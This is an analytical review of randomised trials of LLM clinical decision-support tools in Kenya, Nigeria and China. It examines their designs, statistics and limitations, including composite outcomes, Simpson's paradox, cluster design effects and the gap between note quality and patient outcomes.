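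Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and she heard an abnormal sound. A specialist confirmed that he had a heart defect.

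### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

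Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. Fewer than four in ten patients answered, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If more than half of visits contain an error but about 96% of patients feel better within eight days, most of these errors can't matter much to short-term recovery, and removing an eighth of them would probably change it very little.

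The graders also saw only what clinicians had written. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with it and 490 without. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would get a better grade for recording it, even though the patient's care had not changed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria to avoid relying on notes alone.

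At first, clinicians often did nothing about the alerts. The software also ran invisibly for the clinicians without the tool, so Korom and colleagues could measure the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

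The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, which is plausible, but engineers also fixed the slow replies and revised the prompts during that first month. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the randomised trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in designing or analysing that trial.

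### Why the trial randomised clinicians

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. They enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and counted each patient in the arm of the officer who saw them. The main analysis included 9,347 patients.

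Randomising patients would have given more precise results for the same number of people. But each officer would then have had the tool for some patients and not others, and would have applied what they learned from it to both, so the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without the tool.

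Randomising whole clinics would have separated the arms better, but 16 clinics are too few for chance to balance reliably.

Some contamination was likely even though the trial randomised clinicians. Colleagues in the same clinic could talk, and one clinician in the earlier study described "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Previous use of the tool may have mattered more. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended and drew on the same workforce, so if the new assignment ignored the old one, about half of the control officers had just spent up to eleven weeks with the tool. Anything they had learned from it would have made the arms more alike.

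### A composite outcome

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which trial arm the patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements.

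An outcome that combines several kinds of event in this way is called a composite outcome. Its main advantage is that it happens more often than any of its components, so a trial needs fewer patients. Only 31 patients in the trial were admitted to hospital or died, but 196 had a treatment failure of some kind.

A composite outcome counts a return visit for a persistent cough the same as a death, so the common, milder events dominate the total. At most 31 of the 196 failures, about one in six, involved a hospital admission or a death. If a tool prevented several deaths but caused as many extra return visits, the composite would show no effect.

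Better care may also raise some components and lower others. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool were less likely to omit patient advice and follow-up plans. A patient told to come back if a fever lasts is more likely to do so, and may then count as a failure. Patients who don't get the antibiotic they expected may also seek care elsewhere. Korom and colleagues found that patients sought care outside Penda less often after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). The panel could reject events that did not reflect a real failure, but it had to judge each one from a summary.

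### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, which suggests the tool was slightly harmful. The trial's main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests a benefit. Neither result is statistically significant, but it is odd that they point in opposite directions.

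This is probably because the arms had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the tool arm and 9% in the control arm. Pipeline had 90 patients in the tool arm and 585 in the control arm, while Kawangware had 329 and 24. Each clinic had about six officers, so one or two busy ones could shift how its patients were split between the arms.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A treats sicker patients, so failures are more common there whatever the officers do.

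| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 64 of 1,600 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,200 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 32 of 3,200 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,800 (2.0%) | 108 of 4,800 (2.25%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but total failures are higher with it because two-thirds of the patients treated with it came from the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

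Agweyu and colleagues handled the problem with a model of roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × T + (clinic effect) + (officer effect)

Here p is a patient's probability of treatment failure, and T is 1 with the tool and 0 without. The last two terms let each clinic and each officer have a higher or lower underlying rate. The adjusted odds ratio is e^b, so a ratio of 0.77 means b is about −0.26. Because the model estimates b alongside the clinic effects, the estimate depends much more on comparisons between officers in the same clinic than the raw totals do.

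The paper does not break down the failures by clinic, so it is unclear which clinics caused the reversal. Individual officers could also have contributed. The 103 officers had 196 failures, or about two each, so a single officer with 15 would noticeably change an arm's total.

The adjusted result deserves more weight because it accounts for differences between the arms and comes from the main analysis. But adjustment should not normally change the result of a randomised trial this much, and when it does, the result depends too much on the statistical model. Penda's earlier study had split the clinicians within each clinic evenly between the arms, which makes such imbalances less likely. This trial's published methods describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight but do not mention balancing the arms within clinics.

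The model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because this type of model pulls the estimate for each small clinic towards the overall average.

News reports gave different impressions of the trial depending on which figures they used. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the tool arm had more failures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

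The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer to one more. The abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too strong. If the estimate is right, using the tool with 200 patients would avoid one failure. At four US cents per patient, the model would cost about $8 for each failure avoided, so even a benefit too small for this trial to detect could be well worth having.

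### How many patients it would take

The investigators planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They later wrote that failures were less common than they had anticipated, but the control arm's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. Their assumption that the tool would halve that rate was optimistic, because advice to the clinician can prevent only some failures. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does, and others get worse despite good treatment.

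A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would be a more realistic target and still a considerable achievement. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For the conventional 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. The calculation is then

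n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per arm.

The same formula gives only about 2,300 per arm for a fall from 2% to 1%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The increase here is slightly more than fourfold because a rate of 1.5% varies more by chance than a rate of 1%.

These figures assume that each patient's result is independent of every other's. In a cluster-randomised trial it isn't, because patients of the same officer share that officer's skill and habits, and often a neighbourhood. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if patients of one officer are no more alike in outcome than patients of different officers, and 1 if all of an officer's patients have the same outcome. With m patients per officer, the number required has to be multiplied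 by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The trial had an average of 91 patients per officer. If ρ is 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the trial would need about 20,500 patients per arm, or 41,000 in total, more than four times as many as it had. Even a correlation this small almost doubles the required sample size because it applies to every pair of patients who share an officer.

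The investigators had allowed for a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. On that assumption, the trial as completed had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to about 1.1%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Running the trial longer at the same clinics would not have solved the problem. Each additional patient of the same officer adds less information than the last, and all of an officer's patients together provide no more than 1/ρ independent patients would. With ρ at 0.01, that limit is 100 per officer, or 5,200 for the 52 officers in the tool arm, less than half of the 10,800 needed. Even with the investigators' lower figure for ρ, the limit would be about 9,300. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more officers than the little over 100 Penda had, so the trial would need to include other clinics.

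Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He was probably referring to a difference in hospital admissions and deaths, for which the investigators had commissioned a separate calculation, rather than in overall treatment failure. Hospital admission or death affected 0.37% of patients in the control arm. By the formula above, a trial would need about 60,000 patients per arm to detect a fall of a quarter in that rate, before allowing for clustering. The investigators decided that extending the trial to this scale wasn't feasible.

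### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel of Kenyan physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. These results agree with the earlier study and are better evidence, because the graders were local doctors and OpenAI was not involved.

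Agweyu and colleagues also counted specific decisions and found little improvement. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without, and the panel judged antibiotic use correct in 42% with the tool and 46% without. There were only 315 such patients, so the confidence interval includes substantial effects in either direction. The trial also found no clear difference in unnecessary malaria drugs or in the diagnosis of malnutrition in young children.

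Hypertension is a better test because it involved almost 5,600 adults. With the tool, officers newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of these adults, compared with 5.5% without the tool (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.08). The interval suggests that the tool is unlikely to have increased diagnoses by much. Its effect on the grades for notes does not seem to have extended to diagnosing this common, treatable condition, even though the tool reads every blood pressure entered in the record.

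One difference was statistically significant. Officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% against 54%). The investigators suggest that the tool helped officers recognise some of these patients as already diabetic. This is possible, but they tested about ten such outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

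Antibiotic spending averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without, an adjusted saving of 15 cents (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). That is more than the four cents per patient it cost to use the model, though the four cents excludes software development, support and training. The investigators also chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and they compared several categories of medicine. In its announcement, the University of Birmingham attributes the saving to more cost-conscious prescribing, but the figures could equally reflect cheaper drugs, fewer drugs or shorter courses.

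Patients were equally satisfied in both arms, and about 95% of those surveyed thought their consultation had been the right length.

### Sound advice that clinicians only partly followed

Agweyu and colleagues had the panel review 1,000 red alerts. The physicians judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

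The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers departed from the advice in 805 cases and followed it fully in the other 195. Even if the panel objected to all 195 of those, it must have found at least 521 of the departures (65%) unjustified.

The panel's judgments call for some caution because it worked from records, while the officer had seen the patient and knew what the clinic could provide. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others asked for advice that reflected which drugs were available locally. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time but seldom wrong. A busy clinician may reasonably skip advice that is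 medically correct but adds nothing.

Partial adherence could still help explain why patients did no better, since a tool's effect weakens when officers ignore its advice, as it does when uptake is low. The trial had none of the rankings or special encouragement that Penda used in the earlier study. Consultation times fit this explanation too. In the earlier study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and clinicians seemed to spend much of the extra time responding to alerts. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both arms. The two studies may have measured time differently, but officers in the trial do not seem to have spent long on the tool's suggestions.

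If clinicians follow more of the advice, they may also follow more of the harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 records from the older version, which clinicians had to request. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. The advice completely removed a risk in the clinician's own plan in 118 visits, about as many as received harmful advice. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they were not accepting everything, but they did not reliably filter out the harmful advice either.

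Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would be very unlikely to find none, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm. For the same reason, the trial's 4.2% does not show that the new version is safer.

The investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. Fourteen patients in the tool arm were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control arm. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, which includes almost a doubling of the odds. The investigators call the tool safe in the abstract, but they note in the discussion that the trial had no non-inferiority margin for harm and too few events to rule out rare harms.

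### How pragmatic the trial was

The randomised trial was more pragmatic than the earlier study in some ways and less so in others, as these rough PRECIS-2 scores show.

| Domain | Earlier Penda study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 5: nearly all in-person visits to a clinical officer | 4: all ages and most complaints, but no emergencies or routine check-ups |
| Recruitment | 5: ordinary visits under Penda's general consent form | 3: research assistants screened patients and obtained written consent |
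| Setting | 3: 15 clinics in one private network | 3: 16 clinics in the same network |
| Organisation | 3: champions and individual coaching | 4: existing staff, with the tool built into the record |
| Flexibility of delivery | 4: automatic checks, but clinicians made the decisions | 4: the same |
| Flexibility of adherence | 2: managers tracked and ranked clinicians | 5: no added incentives or enforcement |
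| Follow-up | 5: calls that Penda makes anyway | 2: research calls on days 3 and 14, repeated daily if necessary |
| Primary outcome | 1: physicians' grades for notes | 3: events that matter to patients, as judged by an expert panel |
| Primary analysis | 4: by assigned arm, without mixed visits | 3: by assigned arm, with more exclusions |

Follow-up was the trial's least pragmatic feature, but also one of its strengths. Penda's routine calls had produced outcome data for under 40% of patients, while the research assistants lost touch with only about 1%. Because such calls come after the visit, they are unlikely to change what the clinician does during it, though they could prompt a worried patient to return.

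The earlier study's low score for adherence assumes that Penda would later stop coaching and ranking its clinicians. If Penda meant to continue, a clinic network deciding whether to buy AI Consult would need to know the combined effect of the software and the coaching, which the trial did not test.

Although the trial's analysis was labelled "intention to treat", it left out 1,244 (12%) of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented. The largest group, 570 patients, had seen officers who had not agreed to take part. Another 306 had seen officers from both arms, and 254 had seen more than one officer from the same arm. Such handovers are normal in clinics, often at a change of shift, and the patients involved may have been sicker than average. The trial also lost 61 patients to follow-up in the tool arm and 29 in the control arm. With only 196 failures in total, a few dozen missing results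 could shift the estimate.

All the patients came from one network, Penda, which is urban, private and unusually well organised. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of automatic reminders, along with other improvements, had raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The investigators suggest that the tool might do more in clinics with lower standards. Those clinics may also have slower internet, less complete records and nobody to fix the software, any of which would make the tool less useful.

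A 14-day follow-up is long enough to see whether a chest infection clears, but not whether better blood pressure control prevents a stroke. It could also miss cases like Njeri's. If she had sent the baby home with a diagnosis of a cold, his fever might have gone within a few days, and a caller on day 14 would probably have recorded a success.

Penda designed the tool to make switching models easy, and a newer model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed. But the panel considered about 92% of the red alerts sound, so there was far more to gain from getting officers to act on them than from improving them.

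## Three ways of judging the same care in Nigeria

In Nairobi, the LLM improved clinicians' notes without reducing treatment failures, so a good grade for a note may be weak evidence of good care. Abaluck and colleagues tested this at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, by judging the same care plans in three ways. A physician who had examined the patient rated the plans, laboratory tests showed whether the plans suited three common conditions, and academic physicians later read some of the notes. The academics thought the LLM had improved the plans considerably, but the on-site physicians' ratings and the laboratory tests showed little or no improvement.

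### Two plans for every patient

Community health extension workers, who train for three years, saw the patients first. The worker wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions, some of which could depend on a test result. The software sent the plan to an LLM for comments, and the worker could then revise it. The LLM was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). Between January and May 2025, 21 workers followed this process for 660 patients.

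Every patient had one plan written without the LLM and one written with its help. The researchers randomised only the order in which physicians read the two plans.

Comparing two plans for the same patient is much more precise than comparing two groups of patients. If only half the patients had assisted plans, that half might by chance include more simple colds, which are easier to treat correctly. With two plans for one person, the difficulty of the case affects both ratings and largely cancels out. For a given number of patients,

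(variance with separate groups) / (variance within patients) = 2 / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the ratings of a patient's two plans. Even if ρ were 0, the variance would halve, because each patient supplies two plans instead of one.

Abaluck and colleagues analysed the physicians' ratings for 450 patients using either one plan per patient or both. Using both reduced the standard error for the share of plans with any error from 4.5 percentage points to 1.6. That makes the variance about eight times smaller, which implies a ρ of about 0.75. A study with separate groups would have needed roughly 3,600 patients to be as precise.

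The design that gives this precision also prevents the study from showing whether the LLM helps patients recover, because a patient can't follow two plans and recover separately from each. Nobody carried out either plan. For ethical reasons, a physician examined every patient afresh and provided the treatment. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in slides with the same title as the registration, explained that effects on health are almost always small and that the grant could pay for only about 500 patients.

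Workers also always wrote the assisted plan second. They might have noticed a missing drug just by rereading their first plan, and the study had no plans that workers revised without advice. Any improvement therefore combines the effects of the LLM and a second look, which probably makes the LLM seem more helpful than it was. Learning could make it seem less helpful, since a worker who has had advice on 30 patients may write a better first plan for the next one.

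Workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But some of the changes may not have been new decisions. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) notes that busy clinicians often write down only the next steps and, when they see a fuller plan, may add things they already meant to do.

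### What the physicians on site found

After any laboratory results came back, usually that evening or the next day, the physician read the worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which was which. For each plan, the physician judged what would have happened if the patient had received that treatment instead of the physician's own.

The physicians found something wrong with 64% of the unassisted plans. The figure for assisted plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. Plans that left out a needed drug became slightly less common (by 2.5 points, from 38.3%), as did those that left out care instructions (by 2.2 points, from 41.1%). Missing diagnoses were as common as before, and the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

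Physicians also estimated how much healthy time the patient would lose because of each plan, using a scale with worked examples. An adult loses about 20 minutes from taking an unnecessary malaria drug, and 23 years from not being given the right antibiotics for septic shock. The average loss was about 42 days with the unassisted plans and six days less with the assisted ones, but the standard error was 15 days, because a few disastrous plans largely determine the average.

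The researchers had expected this and had chosen in advance to count the plans with the most severe losses instead. The share of such plans fell by about one percentage point, a change on the edge of statistical significance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the benefit may be concentrated in a few visits where a large error was possible. If so, the benefit could be greater than the nearly unchanged error rate indicates, but confirming this would take a larger study.

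The order in which physicians read the two plans affected their ratings. For the first four weeks, a software error meant that they always read the unassisted plan first, and the researchers discarded those ratings. In the later data, physicians were about seven percentage points less likely to call a plan the less harmful of the two if they read it first. With the unassisted plan always first, this effect alone would have given the LLM a seven-point advantage. In the properly randomised data, the LLM's estimated advantage was 2.8 points and not statistically significant.

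Blinding was imperfect. When physicians guessed which plan was LLM-assisted, they were right 58% of the time, and they gave better ratings to plans they believed were assisted. They may have been biased towards the LLM or assumed that the better plan was the assisted one. Adjusting for their guesses slightly reduced the LLM's estimated benefit.

### What the laboratory tests found

Research staff offered a malaria test to anyone who had had a fever in the past day, a urine test to women and girls with urinary symptoms, and a blood test for anaemia to adults with signs such as lasting tiredness. They offered these tests even if neither the worker nor the physician had ordered them, so they could find cases that both had missed. The researchers counted patients without relevant symptoms as not having the condition, unless a test ordered by the physician showed otherwise.

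| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
| Cases not tested: unassisted plan | 2 | 13 | 45 |
| Cases not tested: assisted plan | 3 | 12 | 44 |
| Cases not tested: physician | 6 | 12 | 45 |
| Tests for patients without the condition: unassisted plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tests for patients without the condition: assisted plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
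| Tests for patients without the condition: physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The LLM reduced unnecessary malaria tests but added others, and it barely changed the number of cases workers would have found. The assisted plans lost one malaria case because of a misunderstanding. The LLM had advised the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

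Clinicians also test to rule things out, so a negative test isn't necessarily a mistake. The assisted plans included 15 more urine tests, one of which found an infection, and Abaluck and colleagues think these tests could be worth having at 50 cents each. The 27 additional anaemia tests also found one case, a lower yield than the 11% among all the adults in the anaemia analysis. The LLM therefore doesn't seem to have picked out the people more likely to have anaemia, although a result this low could easily be due to chance.

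The LLM led workers to test one of the 45 people whose anaemia they would otherwise have missed. With so few cases, the true proportion could be higher, but by a standard calculation it is unlikely to be above one in eight. The study could therefore have overlooked a modest improvement in detection, but probably not a large one.

Treatment did not improve detectably either. Workers planned the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions in 7.4% of the cases checked, and the LLM lowered this by 0.4 percentage points. The study may have understated the usual rate of overtreatment, since the workers knew that researchers were watching and had no patients pressing them for drugs. It also took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare.

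### What the academic physicians found

Three academic physicians in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the plans for 59 patients. Two of them read each patient's pair of plans, again without knowing which was assisted. The researchers had chosen patients for whom the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the plans. The results therefore don't apply to patients in general, but they show how the two groups of physicians judged the same plans.

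| Change with the assisted plan, in percentage points | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Rated the less harmful plan | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four changes were statistically significant in the academics' ratings and none was in the on-site physicians' ratings, which makes the disagreement look wider than it is. The two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close, and the on-site figures are less precise because only one physician rated each plan. The groups disagreed most clearly about which plan was less harmful. On short-term harm, they agreed about individual plans barely more often than expected by chance.

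Abaluck and colleagues traced most of the difference to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often told workers to deal with it, and the academics gave the revised plans more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. For example, when a patient with a painful leg joint had a reading of 163/107, the LLM advised measuring it again and treating it before prescribing naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The academics' preference therefore depended largely on advice that, though sensible, went against the researchers' prompt. The prompt had told the LLM to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition.

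### How notes can improve when care does not

As in Penda's first study, better grades may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because clinicians often don't record what they do. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* describes a study that checked medical records against audio recordings. The records included 83% of the blood pressure measurements that clinicians took, but only 31% of their advice on smoking and 29% of their advice on alcohol.

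Notes can also get good grades while leaving out much of what the patient said. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes from 49 visits at American veterans' clinics with video recordings. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients raised, and nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers could not verify. Yet the reviewers gave the notes an average of more than 4 out of 5 on every quality measure except thoroughness.

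Record reviews are sometimes less misleading than this. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* cites earlier research in which reviewing village health workers' records gave broadly similar results to watching them work, though it overrated some aspects of care. But *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that in developing countries, record reviews correlate poorly with assessments by actors posing as patients.

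An LLM can make the problem worse because it works from the same record as the reviewer. Suppose a worker doesn't look in a feverish child's ears and misses an infection. The LLM may add fluids, a malaria test and advice on when to return, all of which fit the note. A reviewer who has only the note will probably approve, but a physician who looks in the child's ears will see that both the worker's plan and the LLM's missed the infection.

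This explains less of the disagreement in Kano than it might seem to, because the academics also had the test results and the on-site physician's notes. They therefore knew most of what the physician had recorded, but not what the physician had noticed and left out. The objection is stronger against Penda's first study, whose graders had no second account of the patient.

Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether the workers' incomplete observations had made the LLM's advice worse. They replaced the worker's account of the patient with the physician's, kept the worker's plan, and asked the LLM for advice again. The advice on laboratory tests improved somewhat, but the advice on drugs hardly changed. The LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

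With the original notes, the AI system made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Choosing at random would have achieved 53%, so workers did little to filter out unhelpful advice. These figures depend on GPT-5's classification of the recommendations and on taking the physician's plan as the right answer.

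### The case for the academic physicians

The physicians' plans may not always have been right. Laboratory results show that physicians ordered no test for 63 of the 79 cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia, slightly more than the workers missed. The physicians saw these results before rating the workers' plans, so they could correct these oversights, but they had no such check for other conditions. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in the study's analysis plan that the on-site physicians had the best information about the patient but might make mistakes. But the academics reported serious errors by these physicians in only two of the visits they reviewed.

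The academics could well be right about high blood pressure. It usually causes no symptoms until it leads to a stroke or heart disease years later, so a physician treating a patient's joint pain may give it too little weight. But the on-site physicians may have had good reasons to discount the advice. According to the prompt, vital signs were hard to measure accurately at these clinics and patients rarely came back, and long-term treatment is difficult without return visits. Measuring the patients' blood pressure again after six months would be a better way to settle this than asking more physicians to read the notes.

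The World Bank version of the paper concludes that LLM support for such workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. This is a reasonable judgement about where to spend money now, since the study found no clear benefit to weigh against the cost. The study is weaker evidence about what LLMs could do, because it tested one 2024 model at two clinics.

### The study on PRECIS-2

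The study used real patients but was more explanatory than the Nairobi trial, as these rough scores show.

| Domain | Score and reason |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3: ordinary patients, but no emergencies, injuries or check-ups |
| Recruitment | 3: research staff enrolled patients at the clinic with their consent |
| Setting | 3: two private clinics, better staffed than most public ones |
| Organisation | 2: research staff accompanied patients, and a physician saw everyone |
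| Flexibility of delivery | 2: workers had to write a full plan and get advice for every patient |
| Flexibility of adherence | 4: workers could ignore the advice, but answered questions about it after each visit |
| Follow-up | 1: a second consultation and additional laboratory tests |
| Primary outcome | 1: mainly the expected harm from plans that nobody carried out |
| Primary analysis | 4: patients counted whether or not the worker changed the plan, but some ratings were missing |

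Loudon and colleagues designed the tool for trials in which one arm receives usual care, and the unassisted plan only approximates usual care. The worker who wrote the plan knew that advice was coming and that a physician would treat the patient. In 77% of visits, the worker would have referred the patient to a physician anyway, so many of the cases were harder than those the workers normally handle alone.

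In the Kano trial, workers received the LLM's advice for every patient and had a chance to revise each plan. Because of these explanatory features, low use can't explain why the plans improved so little. With the AI stethoscope, by contrast, low use could have hidden a benefit.

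## Chatbots given to real patients

In the Nairobi and Kano trials, LLMs advised health workers, and patients did not use the software themselves. Volunteers in the Oxford trial did talk to a chatbot, but about invented cases, so Bean and colleagues could record only what people said they would do. Two randomised trials published in 2026 gave chatbots to people with health needs of their own. In China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the consultations were shorter. In the United States, new and expectant mothers had a chatbot for a year, but their anxiety and depression were no better than in the control group.

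### An interview in the waiting room

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral letter from a family doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot designed to make up for the missing letter. Patients type or speak on a phone to answer its questions about their symptoms and medical history. PreA then writes a report with up to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report before seeing the patient.

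The developers designed PreA with help from the kinds of people who would use it. In the first round, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 provinces tested it for harmful or biased replies and asked for changes. Their comments led the developers to aim for eight to ten exchanges per conversation. In the second round, the developers tested it on simulated patients, including some who struggled to understand medical language. PreA used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the developers changed the model's instructions and the software around it but did not retrain the model.

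From February to April 2025, research staff approached people in the waiting rooms of two teaching hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, to use it with an assistant's help, or to see the specialist without using it. For the control group, the specialist got a report giving only the patient's age and sex. The analysis covered 2,069 people, about a fifth of them carers, and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines.

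The trial had three primary outcomes. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). On a five-point scale, specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without.

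Having an assistant did not detectably change the length of the consultation, which was 3.17 minutes in the assisted arm. By a standard calculation, any true difference between the two PreA arms is probably no more than about 18 seconds. Most patients who can use a phone therefore seem able to use the chatbot without help.

### Whose time the chatbot saved

In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) objects that part of the saving came from moving work from doctors to patients. Patients spent 3.51 minutes with PreA to shorten their consultation by 1.27 minutes. But they waited more than half an hour to be seen, so the conversation may not have been much of a burden.

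Specialists also had more to read. They spent 0.25 minutes on each PreA report and 0.07 minutes on each control report, so their net saving was

1.27 − (0.25 − 0.07) = 1.09 minutes per patient,

or about 24% of the time they spent on a control patient.

Tao and colleagues also found that specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar specialists outside it saw 24.8, with similar waiting times. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who agree to join a trial may be faster anyway. Each specialist in the trial also saw only about 12 PreA patients in the whole trial. Saving 1.09 minutes on each adds up to about 13 or 14 minutes, roughly enough for three more consultations. The chatbot could therefore explain most of the difference only if each specialist took part for about one shift.

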